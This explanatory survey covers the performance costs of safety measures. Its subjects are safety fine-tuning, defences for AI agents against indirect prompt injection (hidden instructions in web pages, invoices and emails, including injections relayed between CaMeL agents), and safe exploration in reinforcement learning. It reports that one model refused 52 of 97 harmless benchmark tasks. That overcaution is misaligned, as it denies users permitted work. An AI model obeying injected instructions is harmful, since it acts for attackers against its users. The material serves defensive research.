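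The very large losses reported in 2025 therefore seem to come mostly from one training method, in which a model already trained to reason is briefly trained on refusals in unfamiliar wording, with no reasoning problems mixed in. In the same tests by Sun and colleagues, GRPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's score by less than 4 points when it rewarded the model only for safe responses. A smaller loss remains in many of the experiments, but nobody has shown that it is unavoidable.

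### Protecting agents from hidden instructions

A language model becomes an agent when it can use tools, for example to read email or make payments. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in something the agent will read, such as a web page or an invoice, to try to make the agent follow them. The performance loss from a defence is the drop in the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completes. Many measurements of this loss use *AgentDojo* (2024), a benchmark with 97 realistic tasks and 629 security tests.

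Some defences search for suspicious text before the agent can act on it, which can deprive the agent of information it needs. On AgentDojo tasks with an attack in progress, an injection detector cut the share that OpenAI's GPT-4o completed from 60.9% to 32.0%, according to *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025). Repeating the user's request raised the share to 69.9%, probably by keeping the agent on task. The benchmark causes some of the failures. In one test, the planted text replaces the bill the agent has to pay, so no agent could complete the task.

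Combining defences can be much worse than using one. *DefenseComposer* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 defences in 65 combinations of one to four, using Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent.

| Defence | Harmless tasks completed | Successful attacks | Text processed, relative to no defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.0% | 13.3% | 1.0 times |
| Mark outside text and restrict tools | 77.5% | 0.4% | 0.6 times |
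| Four other defences together | 5.0% | 0.0% | about 3 times |

The four defences stopped every attack mainly because the agent could hardly do anything. When Chen and colleagues designed attacks for each combination, 8% succeeded against the four defences and 8% against the pair. So the four defences did no better than the pair against a well-informed attacker, even though they made the agent nearly useless. The pair's effect on performance is less certain than it appears in the table. A difference of 2.5 points is one task out of 40, and with two other models the pair lowered performance by 15 points.

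Most of the four-defence failures came from interactions between the defences. One defence adds a string of symbols to outside text so that the agent can recognise it. In one task, it also added the string to a file's identification number, so the agent couldn't open the file. In another combination, a defence reworded a message that the user wanted posted exactly as written. Passing along the source of cleaned text raised the four-defence agent's completion rate from 5% to 35%, still with no successful attacks in the standard tests. At least 30 percentage points of the loss therefore came from a fixable engineering fault and were not necessary for security.

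Blocking individual actions usually reduces task performance less than altering what the agent reads. *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) describes a system that stops only the offending process or network connection, so the agent can notice the failure and try something else. The system lowered task completion by an average of 0.7 percentage points across four models. A two-layer defence in *LivePI* (2026) sent 8 of 899 tool calls for review during ordinary work and blocked one. This suggests little disruption, though it doesn't directly show how many tasks the agent completed. An agent can also stop and ask when it is unsure, which takes up human time instead.

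Training the agent's model can sometimes improve both task completion and resistance to attacks. *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025) reports that extra training for a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, raised task completion under attack from 24.9% to 31.8% and cut successful attacks from 4.2% to 0.9%. A further round of training eliminated successful attacks but lowered completion to 28.2%. The first round seems to have helped a poorly performing model that had room to improve on both measures, while the second looks more like a trade of completion for safety. However, these were the benchmark's easiest tasks, and the differences in completion could be due to chance.

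CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, offers a much stronger guarantee, and the reason it reduces task performance is clearer. It uses two language models. The first sees the user's request but no outside material, and writes a program that lists every step the agent may take. The second reads the outside material but has no tools. Text hidden in an email can therefore affect the data in the program but can't add a new step.

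CaMeL's weakness is that it must plan before it has read anything. If an ordinary agent finds that a restaurant is full, it can look for another. A CaMeL agent can do so only if its program already included that possibility. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested teams of agents on 112 tasks involving industrial equipment. CaMeL lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 points across five models, and most failures under CaMeL came from committing to a plan in advance. The average loss was 13.4 points for the two strongest models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, perhaps because better models are better at anticipating what could go wrong.

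Chen and colleagues measured a larger performance penalty. With Gemini 2.5 Flash on AgentDojo, CaMeL completed only 30% of harmless tasks and processed almost five times as much text as an undefended agent. The two studies used different models, tasks and versions of CaMeL, so the difference between their results doesn't measure progress.

Peters-Gill and colleagues also found that the guarantee can fail when several CaMeL agents work together. One agent can copy hidden instructions into a message to another, which then treats them as a trusted request. Sending instructions and outside data through separate channels prevented this, but lowered scores by a further 3.2 points on average and 0.85 points for the two strongest models.

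Whether CaMeL's protection justifies the loss in task performance depends on attacks that are hard to measure. On a version of AgentDojo for teams of agents, attacks succeeded against GPT-5.5 in none of 949 tests and against Fable 5 in 1.5%, both without CaMeL. Some of Fable 5's resistance may be due to excessive caution, since Peters-Gill and colleagues report that it refused 52 of the 97 harmless tasks. They suspect that it associated the benchmark with attacks. The count is hard to reconcile with its 69% success rate without CaMeL, so some refusals may have affected only part of a task. These tests used fixed attacks, and their results alone would not justify using CaMeL with either model. In a large public competition, however, more adaptive attacks sometimes succeeded against every leading model tested. CaMeL is most useful to someone who expects adaptive attacks and whose tasks are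 predictable enough to plan in advance.

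## How an agent can explore without leaving what it knows to be safe

An agent normally finds out which actions are dangerous by taking them. To explore safely, it has to rule out dangerous actions beforehand, using measurements from nearby, a simulation or advice from someone with more knowledge. It has accidents if it rules out too few actions and misses good options if it rules out too many.

### Being able to return

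Standard exploration methods give the agent a bonus for going where it has rarely been. The well-known R-MAX method adds the highest possible reward to every unfamiliar action, so the agent keeps trying new actions until it has seen enough of them. The proofs that such methods learn efficiently assume that the agent can get from any state to any other, a property called ergodicity. Under this assumption, the agent can recover from any mistake, though it loses some time.

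A crashed helicopter can't fly home, so the assumption fails for most physical machines. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, therefore made the ability to return their definition of safety. The agent starts in a home state s₀ and follows an exploration policy until someone recalls it at a random time. The exploration policy is safe at level δ if there is a return policy for which

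P(the agent gets back to s₀ after the recall) ≥ δ

With δ = 0.98, the helicopter must have at least a 98% chance of getting home whenever its owner ends the experiment. This probability accounts for both bad luck and the agent's uncertainty about its surroundings.

The definition applies to whole policies because labelling single states or actions as safe is not enough. Suppose a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing each time the agent crosses it. A single crossing might be labelled safe, but a policy of crossing 100 times has only a 37% chance of avoiding a collapse. The agent must also know which way leads back, not just that one exists. If the only way home is equally likely to be on the left or the right, and the wrong choice is a dead end, the agent has only a 50% chance of getting back.

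Deciding whether any policy meets the requirement is NP-hard, so no known method can do it quickly in every case. Moldovan and Abbeel instead calculate a cautious lower bound on the chance of return and require this bound to reach δ. Every policy that passes this test is safe enough, but the test also rejects some safe policies, so exploration may be slower than necessary. In one example, a robot's way back from a square depended on unseen ground with five equally likely heights, only one of which would block it. The true chance of return was 80%, but the method's lower bound was 60% because it doubled the 20% risk. It would therefore reject the move at any δ above 0.6.

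They also simulated a rover exploring 2 square kilometres of real Martian terrain for 15,000 steps. The rover could descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb slopes of only up to 5 degrees, so it could easily enter a crater that it could never leave. The table shows how much the rover reduced its uncertainty about the terrain, measured as entropy.

| Required chance of return | Reduction in uncertainty |
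|---|---|
| 98% | 7,680 |
| 90% | 12,660 |
| 70% | 35,975 |
| No requirement | 3,214 |

Lowering the safety requirement from 98% to 70% let the rover learn almost five times as much. But the rover with no requirement learned the least, because it soon got stuck in a crater. When a mistake ends the exploration, some caution improves both safety and performance, and only caution beyond that level trades performance for safety.

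The safety requirement also slowed planning, from an average of 1.6 seconds per step to 5.9 seconds at the 98% level. The guarantee covers each new plan separately, not the whole expedition. If 100 successive plans each carried an independent 2% risk, the rover would have a 13% chance of getting through all of them safely, although the real risk should be lower because the bound is cautious.

### A limit that holds during training

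Many researchers instead use a constrained decision process, the problem with a limit d on average harm described earlier. If each step produces a reward r and a separate cost c for harm, the agent has to maximise

J(π) = E[ Σ γᵗ · r(sₜ, aₜ) ]

while keeping

C(π) = E[ Σ γᵗ · c(sₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ d

Here sₜ and aₜ are the state and action at step t, the sums run over all steps, and E is the average over many runs of policy π. The discount factor γ, slightly below 1, gives later steps less weight.

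Safe exploration requires C(πₙ) ≤ d for every policy π₁, π₂, …, π_N that the agent uses during training, not just for the final one. The agent may earn little reward while it learns, but it must not exceed the limit d.

Because the limit applies to an average, a policy can meet it and still cause a rare disaster. A policy that does no harm in 99 runs and 1,000 units of harm in the hundredth averages 10 units per run, the same as a policy that does 10 units every time. If a harm must never happen, the designer can instead require a safety measurement to stay above a threshold h at every step.

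### Growing a safe set

Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, developed a method for this stricter requirement. Their agent knows where each move leads but not which states are safe. It starts with a small safe set, the states that it can already certify as safe. It also has to assume that safety changes gradually, by at most L for each unit of distance. It then repeats four steps:

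1. Measure the safety of a state s′ in the safe set. Measurements are noisy, so calculate a value l(s′) that the true safety is very unlikely to be below.
2. Use this value to judge other states. A state s passes if l(s′) − L · distance(s, s′) ≥ h.
3. Add s to the safe set only if the agent can reach it from the set and get back through states that also pass.
4. Among the safe states where a new measurement might enlarge the set, go to the one whose safety is most uncertain.

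Suppose a robot moves along a row of ten cells, one cell at a time. A cell is safe if its safety value is at least h = 0, and the values of neighbouring cells differ by at most L = 2. For simplicity, the robot's measurements are exact.

| Cell | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Reward | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

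The robot starts in cell 1, which it knows to be safe, and measures 2 there. Cell 2 must therefore be at least 2 − 2 = 0, so it passes. Cell 3 could be as low as 2 − 4 = −2, so it doesn't pass yet. The robot moves to cell 2, measures 3 and certifies cell 3, since 3 − 2 = 1. From cell 3 it certifies cell 4, and from cell 4 it certifies cell 5, since 2 − 2 = 0. In cell 5 it measures 1, so cell 6 could be as low as −1 and fails.

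The robot stops there. Cells 7 to 10 are safe, but the robot can reach them only through cell 6. It collects the reward of 10 in cell 4 and never discovers the 100 in cell 9. Further measurements don't help, because they all come from cells 1 to 5.

In this example, the robot loses 90 points because of the safety rule, not because it lacks information. Even with a complete map, it couldn't cross cell 6 without breaking the rule. If cell 6 instead had a safety value of 0.5, a robot with a map would cross it and collect the 100 points. The learning robot would still stop at cell 5 because its measurements couldn't rule out a value of −1, so it would lose the 90 points because it lacks information.

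The robot's behaviour depends heavily on the choice of L. If the designer of the original example had wrongly assumed L = 1, the robot would have calculated 1 − 1 = 0 for cell 6, certified it as safe and driven into danger. With L = 4, it would never have left cell 1.

Turchetta and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the agent very probably stays safe and eventually certifies as safe everything that any method could certify from the same start, to a chosen accuracy. They tested the method on 120 by 70 metres of Martian terrain, with a hill too steep to climb and a crater that the rover couldn't leave. Their rover explored over 80% of the area it could safely reach. A version that didn't seek out measurements likely to enlarge the safe set also stayed safe but covered only a small part of that area. Another version avoided steep climbs but didn't check for a way back, and soon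 got stuck. A rover that explored at random attempted an unsafe move.

In this test, the rover used less cautious settings than the proof requires. The full guarantee covers the whole expedition, so every step into new terrain uses up some of the permitted risk. Turchetta and colleagues found that this makes exploration very conservative. The experiment shows that the method can work, but the theorem's guarantee didn't apply to the rover.

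The method predicts safety with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates values between measurements and how uncertain those estimates are. Its computing time grows with the cube of the number of measurements. *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (Murali, Deka and Baumann, 2026) replaces the Gaussian process with a weighted average of nearby measurements, which takes the same short time to update however many measurements there are. On a Martian map of 40 by 40 cells, the exploration phase took 0.79 seconds, compared with 10.73 seconds for an earlier method that used Gaussian processes. The new method never entered an unsafe cell, while the earlier one did so once. However, the new method expands the safe set more cautiously and needs more steps, so it is a good choice only if the rover's extra time matters less than the computing time saved.

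### How large a penalty has to be

With a penalty instead of a hard rule, the robot in the row could cross cell 6. If the penalty for entering a dangerous cell were 20 points, one crossing would still earn 100 − 20 = 80, far more than the 10 points on the near side. A limit that allowed an average of one unsafe step per run would also permit the crossing. But if cell 6 contains a drop that destroys the robot, the penalty has to be large enough to prevent the crossing.

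Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, worked out how large such a penalty must be. A fast car can reach a point where it hasn't hit anyone yet but can no longer stop in time. Until the crash, it keeps earning rewards for speed. Suppose a crash always follows within H steps of such a point, rewards lie between r_min and r_max, and a crashed agent loses C points at every later step. The best policy then never crashes if

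C > (r_max − r_min) / γᴴ − r_max

If rewards lie between 0 and 1, γ = 0.99 and H = 10, the penalty C must be greater than about 0.106 per step. Over all later steps, that adds up to about 10.6 points, just enough to cancel the reward the car could collect in its last ten steps. If the crash could take 100 steps, the total would have to exceed about 173 points, because the car could collect more reward first and would discount the crash more heavily.

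This guarantee also depends on predicting crashes correctly. The agent in Thomas and colleagues' experiments learned a model of its own movements and used it to simulate ten steps ahead, so it could learn from simulated falls as well as real ones. In tests on four simulated robots, with five training runs each, it earned at least as much reward as several other safe learning methods and had far fewer falls. When they fixed C at different values, a larger penalty led to substantially fewer falls but slower learning. The penalty therefore determined how much learning speed the agent gave up for safety, while the learned model seems to have improved the trade-off itself.

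The theory also calls for the agent to assume the worst outcome its model allows. In practice, Thomas and colleagues used the average prediction because it worked better, and they suspected that assuming the worst made the agent explore too little.

Large penalties early in training can also stop an agent from learning its task. Mani, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning*, showed this with four versions of Leike and colleagues' island game, choosing one at random for each attempt. After early penalties for stepping into the water, a standard agent rated every position as bad and eventually just moved back and forth between two or three cells near the start until time ran out.

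A second agent received the same penalties, but its input included the distance to the nearest water. It learned which positions were risky, kept exploring and found a good route to the goal. The first agent therefore failed because it could not tell dangerous places from harmless ones, not because avoiding water made failure unavoidable.

### Starting from a cautious policy

An agent can also begin with a policy that is already safe but not very good. Its designer might train this policy in a simulator, on recorded data or on human demonstrations. These sources can provide information that the agent couldn't safely collect itself. If cell 6 in the row had a safety value of 0.5, a recording of someone driving a robot across it would show that crossing is safe.

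Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, keep the cautious policy as a fallback while the agent learns a better one. Before each action, the agent adds up

- the cost so far in this run
- a pessimistic estimate of the further cost if it takes the action and then switches to the fallback

If the total is below the limit d, the agent takes the action. Otherwise, the fallback takes over. Suppose d is 25 and, ignoring discounting, the cost so far is 10. If the estimate is 8, the total is 18 and the agent takes the action. If the cost later reaches 16 and the estimate is 11, the total is 27 and the fallback takes over.

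As the agent collects data, its estimates become less pessimistic and it can go longer without using the fallback. But it may never collect the right data if it only looks for high rewards among policies it can already certify. The best policy may lie outside that set, and the measurements needed to certify it may come from places with no reward. Wendl and colleagues therefore give the agent a bonus for visiting places where its model is uncertain. The fallback still limits the risk of these visits.

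They tested the method on a real remote-controlled car that had to drive round three tyres to reach a goal. The fallback came from a simulator that didn't match the car exactly. In five training runs, the car learned to earn about twice the fallback's reward and stayed within its cost limit throughout. The gain did not require a looser limit, but the new policy may have earned some of the extra reward by using more of the permitted cost, and so causing more harm, than the fallback did.

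The proof of safety assumes that the fallback meets the limit in every version of the world that the agent initially considers possible. It also assumes that training consists of separate runs, each starting the car afresh. This partly restores the assumption that Moldovan and Abbeel set out to remove, except that the car no longer has to make its own way back.

### What Safety Gym experiments have found

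Many researchers still use Safety Gym, a benchmark that Ray and colleagues introduced in 2019. In its PointGoal1 task, a simple robot has to reach a goal while avoiding areas where entering counts as a safety violation. In PointButton1, the robot has to press buttons in the right order while avoiding fixed and moving hazards, and pressing the wrong button also counts as a violation.

Mani and colleagues used these tasks to test whether agents could learn for themselves the kind of information that the distance to water had provided on the island. They trained a second network on the agent's own experience to predict how many steps away the nearest danger was, and added its prediction to the agent's input. The table shows average results on PointGoal1 for four standard training methods, with and without these predictions. The cost is averaged over all of training.

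| Training method | Reward, standard | Reward, with predictions | Cost per 100 steps, standard | Cost per 100 steps, with predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 6.25 | 11.63 | 1.61 | 1.49 |
| CRPO | 7.49 | 10.49 | 1.58 | 1.51 |
| SauteRL | 3.63 | 4.46 | 1.08 | 1.05 |
| TRPO-PID | 2.96 | 7.31 | 1.09 | 1.07 |

Among the standard methods, CPO and CRPO earned more reward than SauteRL and TRPO-PID but had higher costs. Adding the predictions increased reward and reduced cost for all four. With them, TRPO-PID earned almost as much reward as standard CRPO at about two thirds of the cost, so the predictions appear to shift the trade-off curve. However, results varied a lot between the five training runs, and most of the reductions in cost were small.

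The trade-off remained. In two other simulated tasks, Mani and colleagues gave safety more and more weight by raising the starting multiplier λ or tightening the limit. Failures and task performance both fell, with or without the predictions.

None of these methods kept the robot within its limit throughout training. The limit was a cost of 10 per run, or 1 per 100 steps if runs lasted the usual 1,000 steps, and every average in the table is above that. For the fallback method, Wendl and colleagues trained a cautious policy on 2 million recorded steps of PointGoal1 and then let the agent learn in the task itself. The agent stayed within its limit and earned more reward than the three methods they compared it with, but someone had to collect the recorded steps first.

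### Changing how the policy updates

*SHAPO* changes how the agent learns from each batch of experience. An agent with little data can't be sure how good its current policy is, so before each update the method finds a policy that behaves almost identically but should perform worse, and works out from there how to improve. This makes the agent react more strongly to rare, harmful actions and less strongly to rare, successful ones. In a simplified case from the paper, the agent draws a single action from a bell curve. If that action is three standard deviations from the agent's usual choice, then with a typical setting a bad outcome changes the policy about 30% more than in ordinary training, and a good outcome changes it about 24% less.

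Researchers combined the method with four existing ones and tested it on two Safety Gym tasks and two simulated walking robots, with five training runs each. It improved reward, safety or both in every case. For example, SauteRL already had the lowest safety cost on PointGoal1, and adding the method reduced it further without lowering the reward. The method also made runs with very high safety costs rarer, which a limit on the average cost doesn't guarantee.

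This is fairly good evidence that the curve shifted, especially since the improvement held at several starting values of λ. But the researchers tuned the new method's two extra settings and left the existing methods' settings fixed, which may have favoured the new method. One of the two extra settings also controls how pessimistic the agent is, so changing it can itself trade reward for safety.

### Accidents in training and accidents afterwards

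Optimistic exploration tries actions whose rewards might be high, given what the agent doesn't yet know. This speeds up learning but can lead the agent into danger. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (Li, Kooij and Spaan, 2026) presents COX-Q, a method that restricts this exploration in two ways. When the predicted cost is over the limit, COX-Q explores only in directions that should not lower the reward or raise the cost. It also shortens any exploratory step that would take the predicted cost over the limit.

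Such a rule can only be as good as the agent's predictions. On five navigation tasks similar to those in Safety Gym, the exploration rule made little difference. Safety costs were rare, so the agent underestimated them early in training and exceeded its limits. Reward and safety also seldom conflicted. In the first 200,000 steps, the agent had to resolve such a conflict less than 10% of the time.

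The rule mattered more in simulated traffic, where a car had to overtake, cross an intersection and turn at a T-junction. Li and colleagues trained each method once on each task, then tested it on 2,000 drives per task. The table totals the results across the three tasks. Unsafe events are collisions and driving off the road.

| Method | Unsafe events in training | Collisions in 6,000 test drives | Test drives that ran out of time |
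|---|---|---|---|
| CPPOPID | 14,179 | 709 | 0 |
| SACLag | 5,290 | 282 | 2 |
| CAL | 3,958 | 245 | 19 |
| ORAC | 10,641 | 143 | 985 |
| COX-Q | 4,582 | 132 | 5 |

ORAC also explores optimistically but doesn't limit costs during training. In this test, both methods estimated costs the same way, so the comparison mainly tests the exploration rule. COX-Q had less than half as many unsafe events in training as ORAC, slightly fewer collisions in testing and almost no drives that ran out of time. If these results hold up in repeated training runs, COX-Q offers a better trade-off between safety and performance than ORAC.

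Compared with CAL, COX-Q mostly trades safety in training for safety afterwards. It had 16% more unsafe events in training, or 624 more, but 46% fewer collisions in testing, or about one fewer in every 53 drives. If all these events were equally bad and the three tasks equally common, COX-Q would cause fewer of them overall after about 33,000 drives. A fleet of cars sharing one policy would soon reach that number, but a single car that had to learn on real roads might never reach it.

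Training in a simulator avoids real accidents altogether, provided the policy still works on real roads. In this simulator, other cars changed lanes instantly and without signalling, which made some collisions very hard to avoid. The results may therefore not carry over to ordinary traffic.

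## What guaranteed safety costs in data and human help

Some mathematical guarantees of safety cover only the policy that an agent returns when training ends, while others cover everything the agent does while it learns. The simulated driving tests made a similar distinction by counting accidents during training separately from collisions afterwards. Researchers have worked out how much extra data or human help each guarantee requires, but only for environments much simpler than a road.

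### A safe policy at the end of training

Take a constrained decision process, with a limit d on a policy's average harm C(π), in which each episode lasts H steps and each step brings a reward and a harm between 0 and 1. The safety margin ζ, also called the Slater constant, is the gap between this limit and the least harmful policy available:

ζ = d − min C(π)

If the limit is 5 and the most careful policy causes 3 units of harm per episode, the margin is 2.

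An agent that learns from samples can't be expected to find the exact best policy, so the theorems allow a tolerance τ. The returned policy has to score within τ of the best policy that respects the limit. With high probability, it must also meet one of two safety requirements:

- C(π) ≤ d + τ, which allows a small violation
- C(π) ≤ d, which allows none

*Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs* (Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári, 2022) compares the two for an agent with a simulator that can show the result of any action in any state. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Li and Yang, 2026) does the same for an agent that must reach each state through its own actions. With S states and A actions, the second agent needs roughly the following number of episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms.

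| Safety requirement | Episodes needed | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | SAH³/τ² | 3.2 million |
| Small violation allowed | SAH³/τ² | 3.2 million |
| No violation allowed | SAH⁵/(τ²ζ²) | 320 million |

The example has 100 states, 4 actions, episodes of H = 20 steps, a tolerance of 1 and a safety margin of ζ = 2. A limit that the agent may slightly exceed adds nothing to the leading term of the bound on the data needed, but a strict limit multiplies the bound by (H/ζ)². Here H/ζ is 10, so the agent needs about 100 times as much data.

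The extra data pays for precision. The agent only has an estimate of how much harm a policy causes, so to be sure of staying within d it must aim for a lower limit, d − Δ, where Δ covers the possible error. Aiming lower costs reward. One way to reach the lower limit is to follow the most careful policy in a share Δ/ζ of episodes and the best policy in the rest. This lowers average harm by at least Δ, and it lowers the average score by at most H · Δ/ζ, since no episode is worth more than H points. To keep this loss below τ, the agent needs

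Δ ≤ τζ/H

In the example, Δ can be at most 0.1, so the agent has to estimate harm to within about 0.1 instead of 1. Statistical errors shrink with the square root of the number of samples, so ten times the precision takes 100 times the data.

No algorithm can remove this factor in general. Vaswani and colleagues constructed problems on which every method that guarantees zero violation needs this much data, even with a simulator. Methods without a simulator can't do better on these problems, because a method with one could imitate them. These are worst cases, and ordinary problems may need much less data.

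A designer can also enforce the limit strictly by giving up some reward. Suppose the agent uses the method that needs less data, which may exceed its limit by 1, but with the limit set to 4 instead of 5. The returned policy then causes at most 5 units of harm, and the agent still needs only 3.2 million episodes. But its score may be up to 11 points below the best, out of a possible 20, with up to 10 points lost to the tighter limit and 1 to the tolerance. Whether this loss is acceptable depends on the problem, since the true loss could be close to zero.

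The margin matters in other settings too. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (2025) covers tasks that never end, and its bound for zero violation also grows with 1/ζ². *Sample Complexity Bounds for Linear Constrained MDPs with a Generative Model* (2025) applies the same two requirements to problems described by features instead of a table of states. A designer who doesn't know ζ can estimate it to within a factor of 2, according to Vaswani and colleagues, but the estimate also takes more samples when the margin is small.

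None of these bounds guarantees safety during training. This doesn't matter in a simulator, but the agent studied by Liu, Li and Yang causes real harm as it learns. At the start of each episode, the policy it returns picks at random from all the policies the agent used during training, including the early ones. The returned policy's average harm is therefore the average harm of training, and it can meet the limit only because safer training episodes offset the ones that exceeded it.

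### Violations during learning

Wei, Liu and Ying (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Instantaneous Constraints*, give the example of an agent that is one unit over its limit in half of 100 episodes and one unit under it in the other half. Its average violation is zero, although it exceeded the limit 50 times. They therefore count only the amount by which an agent exceeds the limit at each step, so that safe steps can't offset unsafe ones.

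Their agent has at least one safe action in every state but doesn't know which it is. They prove that, in the worst case, the expected total violation over K episodes is at least proportional to

√(HK)

Training for 100 times as many episodes multiplies this minimum by 10. The average violation per episode can therefore fall towards zero, but the total keeps growing. The proof uses a "linear" decision process, in which rewards and transition probabilities are weighted sums of known features of each state and action. These problems are fairly simple, so allowing more complicated ones as well wouldn't improve the worst case.

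*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints* (2023) shows that if an agent's average loss of reward per unit of training time shrinks to zero on every problem, then on some problem its total violation must grow at least in proportion to √(ST), where T is the length of training. The condition on reward is needed because an agent that happened to find a safe routine and repeated it forever would add no further violations, but it might never find a good policy.

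Wei and colleagues conclude that an agent with no prior knowledge of safe actions should explore aggressively at the start, so that it makes its mistakes early and can avoid them later. They tested this on a simulated frozen lake, a ten-by-ten grid with hazards, where moves went in the intended direction 90% of the time. Over 1,000 episodes, their agent earned about as much reward as one that ignored the hazards and did far less harm. A standard method that adjusts a penalty weight during training learned little. The advice is reasonable for harms that an agent can survive and repeat, such as scuffing a wall, but not for a helicopter that an early mistake could destroy.

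### Starting with a policy that is already safe

In *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021) prove that an agent given a strictly safe policy before it starts can, with very high probability, avoid all violations while it learns. Its total loss of reward over K episodes still grows only with √K, a rate that earlier methods achieved by allowing violations to grow with √K too. If the agent knows only that such a policy exists, it can keep the total violation below a fixed bound but not at zero.

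Huang, Yang and Liang (2022) report an even more optimistic result in *Safe Exploration Incurs Nearly No Additional Sample Complexity for Reward-free RL*. Their agent first explores without any reward, and must learn enough to find a good policy for whatever reward it receives later. It starts with a safe policy whose average harm is at least κ below the limit, and follows it until it has a good enough model of its surroundings. It then chooses among the policies that stay within the limit even on a pessimistic estimate, and follows the one whose results it is least sure about.

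This works because the limit applies to the average harm of an episode. Suppose the limit is 0.1, the safe policy causes 0.05 units of harm on average, and an untried policy might cause as much as 1. The agent can't follow the untried policy with certainty, but it can follow it with a probability of about 5% and use the safe policy otherwise, since 0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 1 is just under 0.1. The agent can therefore still learn about anything, but more slowly. However, under any limit on average harm, a rare disaster would not count as a violation.

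Is the exploration really almost free? If rewards and harms are rescaled so that neither can exceed 1 per episode, the number of episodes is at most about

(HS²A/ζ²) · (1/τ² + 1/κ²)

compared with HS²A/τ² without a safety limit. Both bounds grow in the same way as τ gets smaller, which is the sense in which safety adds "nearly no" data. But the factor 1/ζ² is still there. With a safety margin of 0.1, it multiplies the bound by 100, just as in the problem of returning a strictly safe policy. If κ and τ are both 0.05, the last bracket doubles the bound again. And if the agent has to obey a different safety limit after exploring, also with a margin of 0.1, the main term grows by another factor of 100. These are upper bounds, so the agent may need less data, but "nearly free" is a fair description only when the margin is large.

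Huang, Yang and Liang agree that zero violation is impossible for an agent that starts with no information, so their result doesn't contradict the lower bounds. Obtaining the safe policy already required engineering work, expert demonstrations or accidents in an earlier system.

### Why a good average isn't enough

An agent with no safe policy could still ask for advice. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) study how often it would have to ask. They define a catastrophe as any irreparable harm, such as a crashed vehicle or a serious medical error.

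The agent's chance of surviving a series of rounds is the product of its chances of surviving each one. With a 99.9% chance per round, it has only a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 rounds (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). To have a 99% chance of surviving all 1,000, it must keep its risk to about 1 in 100,000 per round.

Most learning theory has the weaker goal of making the average loss per round approach zero. Suppose an agent reduces its average risk of catastrophe over T rounds to 1/√T per round. That average is 1% over 10,000 rounds and 0.1% over a million, but the expected number of catastrophes rises from 100 to 1,000, assuming the agent could carry on after each one. To survive, it has to bring the total risk over all rounds close to zero.

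Trial and error can't guarantee safety. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) considers agents that are certain to become optimal eventually, whatever world they are in. Such an agent has to keep trying everything, and under the paper's assumptions, every conceivable event eventually either happens or becomes impossible for the agent to cause. This includes the agent's own destruction, so it ends up either destroyed or too incapacitated to destroy itself.

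### When an agent can stop asking its mentor

In Plaut and colleagues' model, the agent sees a situation in each round and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. The agent never sees how likely a catastrophe is, since in real life people only find out whether one happened. The agent's regret is the mentor's chance of surviving all the rounds minus its own.

The agent also needs a way to apply old advice to new situations. Plaut and colleagues assume that copying the mentor's action from a similar situation adds a risk of at most L times the distance between the two situations. The safe-set methods rely on a similar assumption about how quickly safety changes from place to place.

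Even with this assumption, the agent generally has to keep asking the mentor for help. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the share of rounds in which it asks falls towards zero, its worst-case regret approaches 1 as T grows, meaning that the agent almost certainly doesn't survive in a case where the mentor certainly would.

In their proof, each situation is a random point on a line from 0 to 1, which is divided into many equal sections. Each section has one safe action and one slightly risky one, and advice about one section doesn't help with the others. Suppose there are 10,000 sections, a million rounds and 1,000 questions, with L = 1. At least 9,000 sections receive no advice, so the agent has to guess in about 900,000 rounds and guesses wrong in about half of them. Each wrong guess carries an average risk of only 1 in 40,000 because the sections are narrow, but 450,000 such guesses reduce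 the agent's chance of survival to about 1 in 77,000.

This example is hard because the mentor's behaviour has no pattern. When a mentor's behaviour does have one, the agent can learn it. Suppose the mentor brakes whenever an obstacle is closer than some fixed distance. An agent advised to brake at 20 metres then knows to brake at 10 metres too. Learning theorists measure the flexibility of a set of rules by its VC dimension, which is the largest number of situations for which the set contains a rule for every possible combination of answers. The VC dimension of these braking rules is 1, because no such rule brakes for the farther of two obstacles but not the nearer. In the example with sections, the VC dimension grows without limit as the number of sections increases.

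Plaut and colleagues prove that the regret and the rate of asking can fall to zero if the mentor's policy comes from a known set of policies with finite VC dimension and situations are spread out enough that no opponent can pick each one exactly. The result also holds if an opponent can pick them, provided the set has finite Littlestone dimension, which is a stricter condition.

The agent keeps a list of possible mentor policies. It asks the mentor what to do at random times and gives less weight to policies that would have chosen the wrong action, which keeps the number of mistakes low. Before acting on its best guess, it also checks whether the mentor has ever chosen the same action in a similar enough situation, and asks if not. This check keeps each mistake from being very dangerous.

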